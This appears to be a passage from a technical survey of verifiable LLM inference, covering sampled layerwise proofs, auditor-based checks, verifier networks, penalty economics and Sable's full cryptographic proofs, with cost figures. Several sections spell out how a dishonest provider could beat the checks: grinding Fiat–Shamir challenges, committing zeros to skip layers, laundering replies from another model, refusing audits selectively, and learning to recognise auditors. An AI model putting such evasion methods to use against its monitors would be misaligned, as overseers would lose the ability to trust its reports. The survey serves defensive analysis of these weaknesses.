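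Liu's features contain less information than a full hidden state, but they are easier to read because many correspond to recognisable topics. The leaves also contain a hash of the prompt, which the verifier needs to recompute them, so an auditor can test guesses about the prompt without running any model. Adding a random string that the auditor doesn't know would prevent this, but it wouldn't protect the opened features.

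The path test discloses even more. Each path ends at the input to the first layer, where each token is represented by its entry in the model's vocabulary table, so an auditor with the table can identify the token. The provider also reveals the weights along the path, so a long series of audits would gradually disclose the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead prove in zero knowledge that the values on the path are correct. They expect this to take much less computation than proving the whole run, because a path contains only a small part of the calculation, but they haven't built it.

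## Random challenges: what they cover and who controls them

A verifier that can check only part of a trace can follow one random path through it, or pick a few layers at random and have the provider prove those completely. Either challenge helps only if it covers work that a dishonest provider would skip and the provider cannot predict or influence it.

*Seal, Then Sample*, by Youki Lim and Sam Yong (September 2026), is a good case to study because they measured both coverage and influence, and ran their protocol, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, on a 70B model. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which intends to use the protocol commercially, and nobody has replicated their results.

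### Seal every boundary, prove a few pieces

The provider runs an integer model, a version of M rewritten in exact integer arithmetic, and divides the run into *chunks*. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with two chunks each, and three more steps at the ends of the model bring the total to 163. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. Lim and Yong call this *sealing*. Neighbouring chunks share a boundary, so the output of one is always the input of the next.
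2. A random challenge selects s chunks.
3. The provider proves that each selected chunk turns its committed input into its committed output using M's committed weights. It also proves the first and last chunks, the *anchors*, which connect the trace to the prompt and the reply.
4. The verifier checks that it has proofs for exactly these chunks and that they match the sealed values. It doesn't need the weights.

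The anchors prevent the provider from attaching a valid trace to the wrong conversation. When Lim and Yong changed one word of a reply after the proof was complete, the verifier rejected it. But the anchors don't show that anything between them is correct, because a provider can invent the last boundary and then compute the final chunk from it honestly.

### How often the sample misses

Suppose m chunks are open to selection and b of them are false, meaning that their committed output doesn't follow from their committed input. There are $\binom{m}{s}$ ways to choose s chunks, and $\binom{m-b}{s}$ of them avoid every false one. If all choices are equally likely, the sample misses the cheat with probability

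$$q = \binom{m-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{m}{s}$$

In the 70B run, m was 161 and s was 3. With one false chunk, q is 158/161, so the challenge catches it 1.9% of the time. If the provider repeats the cheat and the verifier draws a new sample for each audit, the chance of catching it at least once reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160.

The detection rate therefore depends on how many false chunks a cheat creates. The table applies the formula to several ways of cheating.

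| What the provider does | False chunks | Caught with s = 3 | Caught with s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launders a reply from M′ | 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs only M′ and commits to zeros | 2 | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Skips 4 of 80 layers | 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| Skips 20 of 80 layers | 40 | 57.8% | 99.8% |
| Runs only M′ and commits to random numbers | 161 | 100% | 100% |

The protocol easily catches crude cheats, but the top two rows show that this guarantees little against subtler ones. In the laundering case, the provider commits to M's trace of the finished reply but changes the last boundary so that the final chunk selects the words M′ wrote, which leaves only the chunk just before that boundary false.

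Llama-2's layers add no constants, so a hidden state of all zeros passes through every layer unchanged. A provider could commit to zeros throughout the middle of the model without running M at all, and only the chunks where the zeros begin and end would be false. This is a variation on two tricks that Song describes and excludes from the guarantees of *FlashProve-Next*. The normalisation check in Sampled Layerwise Proofs limits the size of the normalised values and may reject zeros, but Lim and Yong didn't test this. They warn that the number of false chunks is a poor measure of how much computation a provider saved.

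### What coverage costs

The 70B run used a machine with 2 TB of memory. Sealing the 163 boundaries and proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the 4.34 MiB proof in 46 seconds. The 1,259 seconds exclude running the integer model, which took about 13.5 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, though a provider does this only once.

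Lim and Yong compared sample sizes on a single trace from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the chance of catching one false chunk.

| Random chunks | Time to seal and prove | Share of full proof time | One false chunk caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchors only) | 62.5 s | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 13% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 22% | 11.1% |
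| 10 | 324.7 s | 26% | 22.2% |
| all 45 | 1,256.1 s | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is an inefficient way to catch a single false chunk, since it takes 22% of the work and has only an 11% chance of detecting the chunk. It is worthwhile only against cheats that falsify many chunks.

Proving several requests together is a better way to reduce proving time. Proving time depends mostly on the size of the weights and hardly at all on the length of the text, so the provider can place twelve short requests side by side in one trace. Proving all twelve took 181.9 seconds, or 15.2 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for a single request proved alone. However, all twelve share one random sample, so they count as one audit towards the 160 audits above.

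The proof also covers only the integer model, which is not exactly the model the provider advertises. TinyLlama's integer version chose the same next token as the original at 84.8–84.9% of 334,705 positions. Nobody has measured this agreement rate for the 70B model.

### Retrying until the sample is harmless

Normally, a verifier sends the challenge. With the *Fiat–Shamir* method, the provider instead hashes its own commitment and uses the result as the challenge. Anyone can recompute the hash later, so everyone can check the same proof and no verifier has to be online.

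The provider learns the challenge before anyone else sees the commitment, so it can invent a boundary, seal the trace, look at the sample, and start again if the sample includes a false chunk. Binding commitments don't prevent this attack, called *grinding*, because the provider discards failed attempts before sending them and never changes a commitment it has sent.

Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2 with two false chunks among 25. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the provider only has to commit to the invented boundary again, without rerunning the model. With ten chunks sampled, a single draw that the provider couldn't repeat would have caught the cheat 65% of the time. By retrying, the provider always escaped within a fraction of a second, after three attempts on average and 16 at most.

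If a random challenge misses every false chunk with probability q, a provider needs 1/q attempts on average to find one that does. With one false chunk among 161, even a sample of 160 chunks raises this only to 161 attempts, which take about two seconds at the GPT-2 rate. So if a single false chunk is enough to cheat, the verifier must either control the challenge or check every chunk.

Song makes grinding impractical by ignoring small cheats. The design guarantees detection only if at least a share σ of the computation, or of the chosen tokens, is wrong. One random sample then misses with probability at most 1 − σ, and a provider that makes Q attempts with k samples each succeeds with probability at most

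$$Q\,(1-\sigma)^k$$

By default σ is one half. To keep this probability below $2^{-40}$ for $Q = 2^{64}$ attempts, the design needs 105 samples, including one to allow for errors elsewhere in the proof. Song takes 105 samples from each of three separate pools of work, or 315 in total. At 12.5 milliseconds each, $2^{64}$ attempts would take one laptop about seven billion years. If the challenge comes from outside, Song assumes at most $2^{30}$ attempts and accepts an error of $2^{-20}$, which reduces the total to 153 samples.

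A provider can still falsify 49% of the computation in every reply and always pass. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as switching models or quantizing all the weights, affect far more than half of the computation. Lowering σ to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to generate the proof.

### Controlling the challenge

The usual remedy for grinding is to take the challenge from a source the provider doesn't control, after the provider has sealed its trace. The auditor can send a nonce, or both sides can use a public *beacon*, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule. A beacon is better if other people need to check the result later, because an auditor could have agreed on the nonce with the provider beforehand. Both sides must agree in advance which beacon number to use, or the provider could choose a favourable old one.

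Each request must also have only one accepted commitment. Suppose a sample catches a cheat 66.3% of the time, but the provider registers ten different commitments before the beacon publishes its number. The sample would catch all ten only about 1.6% of the time. Otherwise, the provider can keep one that passes and discard the rest. It gains the same advantage by opening a new session for the same request or claiming that the first attempt failed. Lim and Yong therefore require a registration service that records one commitment per request before anyone knows the challenge. Their software accepts outside challenges, but they haven't built the service.

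A provider can still refuse to answer when the challenge selects its false chunk, by reporting a crash or letting the deadline pass. The penalty for refusing must therefore be at least as large as the penalty for failing the audit, which is fair only if honest providers almost never miss a deadline. Suppose they miss 1% of deadlines, and a cheat with one false chunk also refuses whenever the three-chunk sample includes it. The cheat then misses 2.8%. Telling the two rates apart with 5% error in each direction takes roughly 560 audits, compared with the 160 needed to catch a provider that always answers. Song aims for honest failures in fewer than one reply in a million, which would make nearly every refusal suspicious.

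### Auditors who pose as customers

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests instead of chunks. The provider publishes a commitment to M once, and with every reply it sends a small commitment to the logits it used to choose the words. An auditor sends ordinary-looking prompts as a customer. After receiving a reply, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.

To produce the proof, the provider reruns M at full precision, following the same tokens as the original reply. At each position, it converts both runs' scores to probabilities and measures the *total variation distance* between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.1 means the original run had shifted a tenth of the probability to other tokens. The auditor sees only the distribution of these distances, so M's weights stay secret. It flags the reply if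 too many positions exceed a limit.

Guo and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions:

| Advertised model | What ran | Positions above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | M at 16 bits (honest) | 0.017% | none |
| Llama3-70B | M at 8 bits | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | M at 16 bits (honest) | 0.17% | none |
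| Qwen3-32B | M at 8 bits | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

A low detection rate per reply can be enough to expose a dishonest provider if false alarms are much rarer. If an audit flags 1% of dishonest replies and the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, about 3,000 audits will expose it with 95% probability. At the 42% detection rate for Llama3-8B, 70 audits are enough.

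The weak point is the false alarm rate. Guo and colleagues put it below one in 100,000, but they extrapolated this figure from the shape of the distribution because they had far too few honest replies to measure such a small rate. Even 1,500 honest replies without an alarm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.2%. Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 audits a day and reject a provider with more than three flagged replies, so if the true rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would fail on about one day in three.

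Recording the logits reduced the provider's throughput by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply, but the number of audits doesn't grow with traffic. At a factor of 400, 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 million replies, which is about 0.1% of the daily work of a service that handles a billion requests a day. A small provider with 100,000 requests a day would spend twelve times as long on proofs as on answering its customers.

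These times come from a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, although Guo and colleagues describe their method as working "without trusted hardware". The method doesn't need trusted graphics cards, but the tested version still relies on trusting a chip maker. A cryptographic proof would remove this dependence but take longer.

Guo and colleagues also exclude laundering, because they assume that a provider won't spend more computation than honest service requires. But by the earlier estimates, laundering can save time even when it takes more operations. Their protocol makes laundering harder because the tokens must follow from the committed logits and a random seed, but the provider draws the seed itself. For a reply of a few words, it could run M over the text from M′ and then try seeds until one produces those words from M's logits.

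The protocol depends even more on the provider not recognising auditors. Each audit reveals an auditor, so after a day the provider has 3,000 labelled examples of auditors' prompts and accounts and can learn to spot them. Letting real customers demand proofs for randomly chosen requests would solve this, because the audited requests would then come from ordinary use.

### Challenging the verifiers

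The challenges in *VeriLLM* test the verifiers rather than the provider. The protocol is for a network where many independent machines each run part of a public model. For each part, a scheduler assigns one machine to produce the reply and several others to verify it by running the finished text through the same layers. The verifiers check all of this work, so the machine producing the reply gains nothing by guessing which layers they'll examine. But because most replies are honest, a verifier can skip the work and always report that everything is fine.

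Each verifier must therefore commit to the hidden state it computed for the last token before it sees the provider's values. A random challenge then selects a few of the committed numbers for it to open. A small sample works much better here than in Sampled Layerwise Proofs, because a verifier that did no work gets almost every number wrong. If half of its numbers are detectably wrong, the chance that 28 samples miss all of them is less than one in a million.

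The paper describes two ways to choose the sample. The first hashes the verifiers' commitments after all of them have been posted. The paper claims this makes the challenge unpredictable, but the last verifier to post can grind, meaning it can see the others' commitments and try different versions of its own until the hash produces a challenge it prefers. In the second, the scheduler computes the challenge with a secret key, and anyone can check the result. A verifier can then grind only with the scheduler's help, but the protocol is supposed to withstand a dishonest scheduler.

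It also assumes an honest majority among all verifiers in the network in one place, and at least one honest verifier for each task in another. The difference matters because the verifiers assigned to a task are a small sample. If 30% of a large network is dishonest, a group of three has a dishonest majority 21.6% of the time and no honest member 2.7% of the time. A provider that such a group wrongly rejects can appeal once to a larger group. But a dishonest provider that the group wrongly accepts won't appeal, so it is caught only if an honest verifier in the group submits a cryptographic proof of the error.

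In tests with a 7B model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, verification took 0.78% of the inference time. As with laundering, this speed advantage disappears on fully loaded hardware. Three verifiers would then roughly quadruple the total computation, unless the network verified only some of its replies.

### What penalty makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose an honest reply from the 70B model takes one unit of computation. The provider uses the 7B model for a share ε = 10% of requests, saving g = 0.9 units on each. Auditors check a = 1 request in 10,000, and an audit detects a substituted reply with probability d = 42%, the lowest rate that Guo and colleagues measured when Llama3-8B replaced Llama3-70B.

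Each audit exposes the provider with probability εd = 4.2%. A provider with a million requests a month faces 100 audits, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

$$1-(1-0.042)^{100} \approx 98.6\%$$

To find the penalty F that makes cheating unprofitable, consider a single substituted request. It saves g and leads to a penalty with probability ad, so cheating loses money on average if

$$F > \frac{g}{a\,d} = \frac{0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.42} \approx 21{,}400$$

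units, about 2% of what the provider spends on computation in a month. The share ε doesn't appear in this formula. Cheating less often reduces the savings and the expected penalty in the same proportion, so it only delays detection.

Lim and Yong state the same condition and apply it to weak sampling. When one chunk is false and the verifier takes three samples in the 70B model, the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain if the verifier challenges every request. The penalty must exceed 537,000 times the gain if it challenges only one request in 10,000.

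Large penalties also make false alarms expensive. If honest replies fail at a rate f, an honest provider loses gf/d per request at the minimum penalty. At f = 0.2%, this loss is about 0.4% of its computing costs. It is negligible if f is one in 100,000, as Guo and colleagues claim.

A penalty also has to be enforceable. A well-known company risks its contracts and reputation, but an anonymous seller can disappear, so many networks require a deposit. *EigenAI* (2026) has two kinds of audit. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen nodes rerun a request, but they can't impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns it, and the provider loses its deposit if at least two thirds of its members find a mismatch. By the formula above, light audits deter nobody unless they lead to full challenges.

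Customers can also challenge suspicious replies. *TAO* (2025) adds the rate of voluntary challenges to the rate of random audits, so *a* in the formula becomes their sum. A network shouldn't count on voluntary challenges, though, because customers have little reason to pay for them while a provider appears honest.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) examines a network that audits suspicious providers more often. If a provider cheats at rate p, its average payoff per round is

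$$\Phi(p) = r + p\,\big(\Delta - h(p)\,S\big)$$

where r is its honest income, Δ is the gain from cheating once, S is its deposit, and h(p) is the chance that a given cheat costs it the deposit. Auditing suspicious providers more often makes h(p) grow with p, so ε no longer cancels out as it did above. A provider that rarely cheats attracts little suspicion and faces only the basic audit rate. If that rate alone is too low, so that h(0)S is less than Δ, occasional cheating pays even when frequent cheating doesn't. The same model keeps the deposit locked for some time after a provider asks to leave, since the provider could otherwise cheat in its last round and withdraw the money before an audit finds the evidence.

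## Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation

A provider can prove every step of the run at once. A single false number makes the proof fail, except with a probability too small to matter. The verifier needs neither M's weights nor a second run of M. The schemes in the last section check a random sample of steps, which can miss a false one, so they depend on repetition and penalties.

### What the provider proves

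The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each request, it then proves that those weights, the prompt and the random seed produce exactly the reply it sent. In *Sable*, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai (Solberg, 2026), the proof also covers the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. Without a stopping rule, a provider could cut a reply short and still prove it, because the first half of a correct reply also follows from the weights.

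The claim covers the complete prompt. If the provider puts hidden instructions in front of the user's text, it can only prove a claim about the combined text, which the client rejects. A company that keeps its system prompt secret can't use Sable as it stands.

The provider proves a single prefill pass over the prompt and reply, plus the choice of each token, instead of hundreds of decoding passes.

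Parallel serving fails because of that last part. If a provider tries to pass off a reply from M′ as M's, and M would have produced a different token at even one position, the claim is false and the provider can't prove it. For long replies, this happens even when M′ is closely related to M. In Solberg's measurements, the most likely next token differed between an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original at 4.5% of positions.

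The client can wait for the reply before asking for a proof, as long as the request already fixed the seed. In schemes that check hidden states, a late request lets a provider that served another model run M afterward and pass. Here the reply is the commitment, so running M later can't produce a valid proof of a reply that M wouldn't have given. Very short replies are an exception, because a substitute model M′ can often match them. If M′ gives the same yes-or-no answers as M 90% of the time, a provider that serves M′ and runs M only for audits passes 90% of the audits. In those cases the user gets the answer M would have given, even though the user paid for M and M′ produced the reply.

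### Checking a sum without adding it up

Sable and several related systems rely on the *sumcheck protocol*, which lets a verifier check a sum of a billion terms with about 30 short messages and one evaluation. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation attributes the protocol to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

For example, let f(a, b) = 2a + 3ab + 1. The provider claims that the values of f add up to 11 when a and b each run over 0 and 1. The claim is correct, since 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 11, but the verifier wants to check it without adding the values.

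1. The provider adds over b only and leaves a open as X. It sends f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 7X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 4, and computes 7·4 + 2 = 30. The provider now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 30.
3. The provider sends f(4, Y) = 9 + 12Y. The verifier checks that 9 + 21 = 30.
4. The verifier picks another challenge, say 5, and computes 9 + 12·5 = 69. It works out f(4, 5) = 8 + 60 + 1 = 69 itself and accepts.

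Suppose the provider claims 12 instead. The values of its first message at 0 and 1 must now add up to 12, so it can't send the true line, 7X + 2, but it might send 8X + 2. The two lines meet only at X = 0, and at the challenge 4 the false one gives 34 where the true one gives 30. The provider then has to send another false line to support 34, perhaps 9 + 16Y, which gives 89 at the challenge 5. The verifier computes f(4, 5) = 69 and rejects the claim because the two values don't match.

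The provider escapes only if a challenge happens to fall where the true and the false line cross, and it has to send each line before it learns the challenge. In general the messages are polynomials of some degree d, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With n variables and challenges from a finite field $\mathbb{F}$ with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements, a false sum therefore passes with probability at most

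$$\frac{n\,d}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) aims to check the proof of this bound by computer. Sable draws these challenges from a field with about $2^{124}$ elements, so for 30 variables and degree 2 the probability is about $2^{-118}$. The provider computes the challenges itself with the Fiat–Shamir method, so it can retry, but the probability is too small for retrying to help.

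### From sums to a language model

To apply sumcheck to a matrix product, the provider and verifier treat lists of numbers as polynomials. The earlier example of Freivalds' check used

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix},\quad y = Wx=\begin{pmatrix}17\\39\end{pmatrix}$$

The line ỹ(R) = 17 + 22R gives the two entries of y at R = 0 and R = 1. Similarly, x̃(K) = 5 + K gives the entries of x, and W̃(R, K) = 1 + 2R + K gives the four entries of W. Longer lists need more variables, one for each binary digit of an entry's position.

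The verifier picks a random R, say 3, where ỹ(3) = 83. If the product is right, then

$$83 = \sum_{k\in\{0,1\}} \tilde W(3,k)\,\tilde x(k) = 7\cdot 5 + 8\cdot 6$$

This is a sum over 0 and 1, so sumcheck applies. The provider sends (7 + K)(5 + K) = K² + 12K + 35, and the verifier checks that 35 + 48 = 83. At the challenge K = 2, the polynomial equals 63. The provider states that W̃(3, 2) = 9 and x̃(2) = 7, and the verifier checks that 9·7 = 63.

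One claim about y has now become one claim about W and one about x. Since x came out of an earlier step of the model, the verifier can treat the claim about x in the same way. It works backwards through the layers, from the reply to the prompt, whose tokens it knows. It leaves the claims about weights until the end.

Proving that a matrix product is correct takes the provider little extra work. Justin Thaler showed in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) that the provider can compute the product of two n × n matrices by any method and then needs only on the order of n² further operations for the proof. For 1,000 tokens and a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the product takes 67 billion multiplications, while the two inputs together have only 75 million entries. Matrix products make up most of a model's arithmetic, but most of the work of proving the whole computation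 comes from the model's other operations.

Some operations, such as rounding and *softmax*, which uses exponentials to turn attention scores into proportions, are not polynomials of low degree. The two sides therefore agree on a table that lists every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table. For rounding, a list of permitted remainders is enough. Suppose the model divides 39 by 4 and rounds to 10. The remainder, 39 + 2 − 4·10 = 1, is within the permitted range of 0 to 3. A result of 9 would leave 5, and 11 would leave −3, so only 10 passes.

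To check all the lookups together, Sable uses an identity called LogUp:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{Z-a_i} = \sum_{v} \frac{m(v)}{Z-v}$$

The left side sums over the values $a_i$ that the provider looked up. The right side sums over the table entries v, and m(v) counts how often the provider used each one. If the table holds 0 to 3 and the provider looked up 1, 3 and 1, then at Z = 5 the left side is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 and the right side is 2/4 + 1/2, so both equal 1. A value from outside the table makes the two sides differ at almost every Z, and the provider has to commit to its values and counts before it learns the verifier's Z. A chain of sumchecks then proves the two sums.

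The identity can hold even when some values are false, because modulo a prime p, p copies of the same false value add up to zero on the left side. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most $2^{30}$, about half of p.

When the verifier has worked back to the prompt, it still has a list of unproven claims about the weights, such as W̃(3, 2) = 9. The provider proves them by opening its commitment to the weights at those points. Sable encodes the weights with an error-correcting code that doubles their length, builds Merkle trees over the result, and opens 153 random positions. This avoids the trusted party that Baser and colleagues need for their polynomial commitments. Only this step checks which model the provider used. If the provider ran everything with the weights of M′, its numbers would be consistent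 up to this point, but its openings wouldn't match the published commitment to M.

The client has to get that commitment and the contents of the tables from someone other than the provider, because a provider that chose its own table for the exponential function would be changing the model. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and the tables.

### Why the model has to use integers

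Sumcheck proves exact equations, which floating-point arithmetic doesn't satisfy because it rounds. At 32-bit precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. The order in which a graphics card adds numbers depends on its software and on how many requests it processes together. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores, and occasionally a different token. A different token changes the rest of the reply, so there is no single correct reply to prove.

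Sable therefore proves the computation of an integer model, as Sampled Layerwise Proofs does. Sable represents the weights and the inputs to matrix products as whole numbers from −127 to 127 with power-of-two scales. It looks up exponentials in a table whose entries are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. A program converts the published 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-32B to this format in under four minutes.

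Proofs are faster with a small prime p. Sable uses 2,130,706,433, which fits in a 32-bit machine word. But an equation can hold modulo p and still be false for ordinary integers, just as 3·5 = 2 holds modulo 13. Solberg therefore limits the values in every step so that both sides of each equation stay below p. These limits are easy to get wrong. During development, one rounding step lacked a limit on its input, and a random search found false values that satisfied its equations. Solberg has since fixed this error and tests for it. The sumcheck theorem doesn't rule out such errors, because it only guarantees that the equations hold, not that they describe the model.

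The integer model also leaves some cases undefined, because an intermediate value could in principle exceed its limit, and an honest provider would then have to abort. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary prompts or in 160 adversarial sequences. If the weights are public, a client can check whether an abort was genuine by rerunning the request.

The proof covers only the integer model, so the provider has to serve that model to anyone who may ask for a proof. A reply from the ordinary 16-bit software would usually fail verification. Solberg wrote a serving program for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with SGLang, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point copy. With a single request, the integer model generated text slightly faster. With 32 requests of 4,096 prompt tokens and 512 reply tokens each, it produced a total of 213 tokens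 per second, compared with 366 for the 8-bit copy and 196 for the 16-bit original. A provider that now serves 8-bit weights would therefore lose about 40% of its throughput even before generating any proofs, though Solberg attributes part of the gap to less polished code.

### From GPT-2 to 32 billion parameters

zkLLM, from 2024, combined sumcheck with lookups for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Sources disagree on how much text its 803-second proof for Llama-2-13B covers. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days to prove, which is 803 seconds multiplied by 2,000. Solberg instead counts 2,048 tokens for the one proof. If that is right, a single pass covers the whole text and takes 13 minutes. The same estimate adds 23 days for commitments, but according to Solberg the provider makes that commitment once per model, in 986 seconds. The ten hours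 that Pal and colleagues give for 100 tokens seem to rest on the same multiplication.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by the problem of a provider that secretly runs a smaller model. The system proves a run of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in less than 25 seconds, 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier system that compiles models into general-purpose proofs. Solberg points out that the paper doesn't report how many tokens the run contained.

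Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, dispute that zkGPT or zkLLM proves a full reply, describing zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and saying that zkLLM covers only components such as softmax. DeepProve proves all the tokens generated for a prompt. As in Sable, the provider certifies the finished text and doesn't have to prove the generation loop. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so a 500-token reply would take about three minutes with GPT-2 and six with Gemma 3. Splitting the work across many machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

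Another approach is to prove each layer separately and link the proofs with hashes. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports proofs totaling only 83 KB for a 12-layer model, and its tables for softmax and similar steps change the perplexity by less than 0.0001. But Wang measured whole layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, a sixth of GPT-2's 768. For GPT-2, the paper projects about 14 minutes on a graphics card, much slower than Qu and colleagues measured.

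### What a Sable proof costs

Solberg measured much larger models, all on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card with 96 GB of memory. The fourth column compares the proving time with the time Solberg's own serving program takes to answer.

| Model | Text in the proof | Proving time | Multiple of inference | Proof size | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
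| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 45 | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 53 | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 17 | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

At a rental price of $2.50 per hour, the 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of the speedup comes from a newer graphics card, and zkLLM also hides the weights, which Sable doesn't.

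The multiples come from an unusual workload in which each request had a long prompt and only 16 tokens of reply. Proving time depends on the total length, while answering takes much longer when more of the text is reply. At the measured 37 milliseconds per decoded token, a request with 2,048 tokens of prompt and 2,048 of reply would take about 77 seconds to answer if processed alone, and the proof would take 1.2 times as long. A busy provider that answers 32 requests together would spend roughly 5 seconds per request, raising the multiple to about 17. Solberg puts the multiple for the original workload at about 90 when the comparison is with the 8-bit copy in SGLang.

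Proving time doesn't fall in proportion to the length of a request. Proving four sequences took 2.74 times as long as proving one, which suggests that about 39 of the 92.5 seconds for one sequence go into work that every proof needs, such as handling the weights and the tables. At that rate, a request with 500 tokens of prompt and 500 of reply would still take roughly 50 seconds. A provider can share this fixed work among several requests by proving them together, but the verifier of a joint proof needs all the prompts and replies in it, so the requests should all come from one client.

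Few customers would pay for a proof with every reply, and they don't need to. If a provider has to prove one reply in 1,000, chosen after it has answered, a proof that takes 50 times as long as the answer adds 5% to its computation. An audit of a long reply exposes M′ almost every time. With the 70B/7B saving of 0.9 units per request, the penalty formula from the last section requires a fine of only

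$$F > \frac{0.9}{0.001 \times 1} = 900$$

requests' worth of computation. The low detection rates of sampled proofs no longer inflate the fine, though refusals remain a problem.

The size of the proof is more of a problem. At each of the 153 random positions, the provider opens four numbers from each of the 32,600 columns in which Sable arranges its data. These numbers alone take up 76 MiB. The whole proof takes about 11 seconds to download over a 100-megabit connection. The verifier then needs 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Much of that time is due to parts of the program being in Python, and Solberg expects a fully compiled version to take a few seconds.

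A *recursive proof* would shrink the data. The provider would prove that it holds a proof the verifier would accept, and send only this second, smaller proof. Solberg has built the component that proves the hash computations, and estimates that hashing would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens. The other components don't exist yet. Until they do, Solberg recommends Sable for auditors, and only for models with public weights, because each proof reveals a little information about the weights.

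Solberg calculates a soundness error of $2^{-103}$ for each attempt at a false proof. A provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have less than one chance in 500 billion of getting a false proof accepted. This figure includes the protection from a puzzle that the provider has to solve, using about a billion hashes, before it learns which positions to open. Without the puzzle, the error would be $2^{-73}$ per attempt.

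Solberg points out one gap in the calculation. No published theorem covers the exact combination of techniques that Sable uses to test the encoded columns, so that part of the argument combines several known results. Its estimated error is far smaller than the others, so there is room for the true error to be somewhat larger. The code is public, and its test suite alters each message of a small proof in turn and confirms that the verifier rejects every altered version. But Solberg is the only author, and nobody has yet reported an independent review.

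### Fixing the random choices

Sable also prevents the provider from trying seeds until it finds one that suits it, which IMMACULATE doesn't prevent. The client sends a 256-bit nonce with the request. The seed is a hash of the nonce, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the settings, so the provider can't influence it.

For each token, the integer model turns the scores into whole-number weights, and a hash of the seed and the token's position supplies a random fraction. Suppose three tokens have the weights 600, 300 and 100, and the fraction is 0.7. The model multiplies the fraction by the total weight of 1,000 and gets 700. The first token covers 0 to 599 and the second covers 600 to 899, so the second token is the only correct choice. The proof also covers this calculation, which adds only 0.08 MiB and no measurable time.

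A provider could still refuse to answer until a new nonce gives a seed it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only after the provider has committed to answering. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the seed has no effect. The provider can then store a reply and its proof and reuse both when it receives the same prompt again. This is harmless because M would give the same reply.

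### How far the integer model departs from the original

The value of such a proof to a customer depends on how closely the integer version follows the original 16-bit model. Solberg compared the two on Wikipedia text, MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table also includes results for an ordinary 8-bit floating-point copy. "Same token" is the share of positions at which the copy and the original give the highest probability to the same next token, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points.

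| Model | Copy | Perplexity | Same token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8-bit floating point | +0.7% | 95.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8-bit floating point | +0.5% | 94.8% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8-bit floating point | +0.3% | 95.9% | −0.3 | −0.5 |
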